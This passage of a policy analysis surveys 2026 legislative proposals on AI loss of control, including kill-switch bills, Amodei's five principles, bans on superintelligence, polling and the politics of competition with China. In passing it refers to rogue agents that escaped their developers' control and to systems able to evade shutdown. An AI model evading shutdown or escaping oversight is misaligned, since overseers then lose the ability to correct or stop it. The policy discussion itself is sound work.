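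Some Republicans have backed measures aimed directly at loss of control. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, a week before Anthropic began disclosing its incidents. Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to use that ability if a system could cause catastrophic harm.

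A kill switch may appeal to people who dislike regulation because it imposes little burden until there is an emergency. It would not help against a system that nobody can stop, because the switch would already have failed. A duty to maintain a working switch could still prevent some of these cases if developers have to test it before a model becomes capable of evading it.

In September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce a kill switch bill in the Senate too. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that neither his bill nor those from Josh Hawley and Bernie Sanders had a timetable for a vote. Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders to hold one, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Saxena (2026) reported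 in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei's essay of 30 November proposes principles for a law rather than a bill. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes all five:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
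2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The government could block releases, training or internal use.
3. Evaluators based inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement.
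5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The first three cover both risks, and the last two are almost entirely about loss of control. One form of speed limit is a waiting period before a much stronger model can be used to help build its successors. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training each model before using it for such research, so the proposed law would require a wait at least four times as long.

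Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This puts him closer to the 47% of Americans who chose slowing down than to the 30% who chose stopping.

Other company leaders spoke out on the same day. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and for developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. But Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". The leaders seem to agree more on the general direction of policy than on a bill that Congress could pass.

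### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar unveiled their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons and says that companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

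The definition of superintelligence could cover more systems than the name suggests. It includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A regulator might decide that some existing models already qualify. The definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out actions to disempower humanity, without specifying whether a person is directing it. Although Sanders presents loss of control as the main danger, the ban would therefore apply both to an AI that acts alone and to one that a general could use to overthrow the government.

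Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, said the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Fortune wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

In Britain, ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would cover systems that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or circumventing human authorities, which is close to a legal definition of loss of control. It would create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a global ban. But it is a private member's bill, and these rarely become law without the government's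 support.

| Proposal | Main target | Backers | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Both risks | Trahan (Democrat) | Proposed, no vote |
| MONITOR Act | Both risks, mostly at release | Schiff (Democrat) | Introduced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Both risks, with limits on pace | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Introduced 23 July |
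| Amodei's plan | Both risks, with limits on pace | Anthropic's chief executive | Outline in an essay |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Loss of control | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat), some AI company staff | Unveiled 23 September |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Loss of control | Sobel (Labour), ControlAI | Introduced as a private member's bill |

### Why popular rules stall

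Legislators risk little by ignoring a majority that votes on other issues. In the June poll reported by Jain, 27% of voters thought extinction through AI likely, but 25% thought so and left AI out of their top two issues. That leaves only about two points of the 6% who named AI, so about two thirds of the voters who cared most about AI must have had other reasons, probably including jobs. A politician trying to win over these voters would do better to talk about work than about loss of control.

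The poll predates most of the disclosures about rogue agents, and how much people care about AI can change quickly. Jain compares AI to abortion. Polls showed that ending Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling. A serious AI incident could have a similar effect. But rules that legislators write during a crisis may be hasty, and after a true loss of control, it might be too late for any rule to help.

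Party division is less clearly an obstacle, because Democrats and Republicans agree on some policies but not others. Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. The gap was much wider in the AP-NORC poll two months later, when 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Some Republicans apparently want rules but not a slowdown, though Trump's stance may also have widened the gap.

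The parties have also switched positions on trust in AI. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while among Republicans it rose from 45% to 56%. Overall confidence stayed at about 46%. The switch suggests that people's views of AI depend partly on who is in power and which party the industry seems to support, in which case the parties could switch again.

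Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither, according to Labow. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. That could encourage Republicans in Congress to distance themselves from him, but disapproval matters less if voters see no better alternative.

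The presidency matters more than these differences in opinion. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has called AI a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the administration to veto anything Congress passed. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, so many Republicans would have to vote against Trump. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, was more hopeful that Republicans would cooperate, because they had "seen the consequences of their inaction".

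### Competition with China

Competition with China seems to matter more to politicians than to the public. Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks it would give China an advantage. According to Ortutay and Sanders, slightly fewer than half of Americans said it was extremely or very important that the government's approach to AI include competing with China, while about eight in ten said the same about keeping AI under human control.

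However, respondents rated each goal separately and never had to choose between them. Quinnipiac's question about standards mentioned that they could slow development, but not that China could take the lead. Support for slowing down might fall if a pollster mentioned both, and opponents of a bill would bring up China. A fair question would also mention that an AI system nobody can control is dangerous whichever country builds it.

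China is a bigger problem for policies against loss of control than for most policies against misuse. A country can prosecute its own fraudsters and require its own companies to refuse dangerous requests, whatever other countries do. But if one country limits the pace of AI and another doesn't, the second country's systems could still escape control and endanger people everywhere.

Amodei proposes slowing AI development in the US while making it harder for China to catch up. He would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop China from using foreign data centres remotely, and protect model weights from theft. This could give American companies time to be careful, though it may also make China less willing to cooperate. Still, Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This modest measure helps with both misuse and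 loss of control, and neither country has to slow down to use it.

### Do the warnings serve the industry?

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. His argument is about fixed costs. Audits and risk assessments cost roughly the same for a small company as for a large one, so a company with billions in revenue can easily afford them but a start-up may not. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

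One reply to the charge of regulatory capture is that the leading proposals are aimed at the few companies that build the most advanced models. The original FRONTIER Act also varied its requirements with the size of the developer. A start-up that adapts a small model for law firms would not have to follow the frontier rules unless legislators defined "frontier" carelessly. But safety advocates point out that people can download small models and remove their guardrails. Exempting these models can therefore leave a gap in protection against misuse.

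The plan would also restrict Anthropic itself. The government could block its models, and a waiting period would most hold back the company with the best model to use for research. But an industry-wide limit on pace could also make it harder for rivals to overtake the leader. Anthropic has already accepted some setbacks voluntarily, including a delay in training its next model from November to January, but a company can accept a short delay and still benefit from a law that slows its competitors.

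The best evidence against the charge is that people who would gain nothing from capture want stricter rules than the companies do. Sanders is one of the industry's harshest critics. AI company employees who endorse a ban on superintelligence are asking for a law that would badly damage their employers' business. A warning can also be true even if it benefits the person who gives it. Whether AI systems can escape control is a technical question, and outside evaluators can investigate it without trusting Amodei.

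Suspicion is more justified when a company drafts the law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws and defined a catastrophic incident as one that caused at least 50 deaths. An agent that escaped its developer's control without killing anyone would fall outside that definition.

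An Anthropic policy official later retracted parts of the bill. In the company's defence, state laws in California and elsewhere also define catastrophe by the number of deaths, and Anthropic says it opposes overriding state laws unless rigorous federal rules replace them. The episode still shows why legislators might believe a company's warning but reject the policy it proposes.

Distrust of AI leaders leads legislators to different conclusions. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, told Curi, "You cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe", which is an argument for regulation. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary", which sounds more like a reason to ignore Amodei. In the ControlAI poll, only 9% of Britons trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing regulation. Such distrust probably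 increases support for binding rules and makes it harder for AI companies to get the rules they favor adopted.

### How far opinion constrains policy

Politicians' AI proposals focus less on misuse than public opinion would suggest. The public and national security practitioners both rank misuse first among AI risks, but the boldest powers in the 2026 proposals, such as shutdown orders, bans and limits on the pace of AI development, are mainly meant to prevent loss of control. None of the proposals centers on customer checks or penalties for criminals who use AI.

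The timing also suggests that legislators responded more to what they themselves learned about AI than to any change in the polls. A majority of Americans already supported a six-month pause in 2023, and 71% said in May 2026 that AI was developing too fast. The three main bills appeared or took their current form between July and December 2026, during the disclosures about rogue agents and the companies' calls for regulation. Beyer cites "recent AI incidents" and warnings from experts, and Schiff cites agents that developers couldn't control.

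Opinion may have had more influence on what sponsors left out. The original FRONTIER Act proposed uniform national rules, but by December none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Preventing states from regulating AI is hard to defend when 86% of the public wants companies to meet independent standards. But state governments and safety campaigners also opposed it, so public opinion doesn't fully explain the change.

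The White House has done more about AI safety than its rhetoric suggests. AI companies signed a voluntary accord there on 29 September, and Trump's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Trump may have been responding to the polls, the incidents or the companies, and no public evidence shows which mattered most. Trump or a later president could reverse executive action.

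So far, perceptions of AI risk seem to have made strict rules politically safe to propose, but they haven't made inaction risky. Executives outside the AI industry add little pressure to regulate, since they mostly worry about their own projects and lawsuits. That may change in 2027, when a Democratic Congress could send Trump a bill limiting the pace of AI development. If he vetoes it, Republican legislators will have to decide whether they can safely side with him when 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast.
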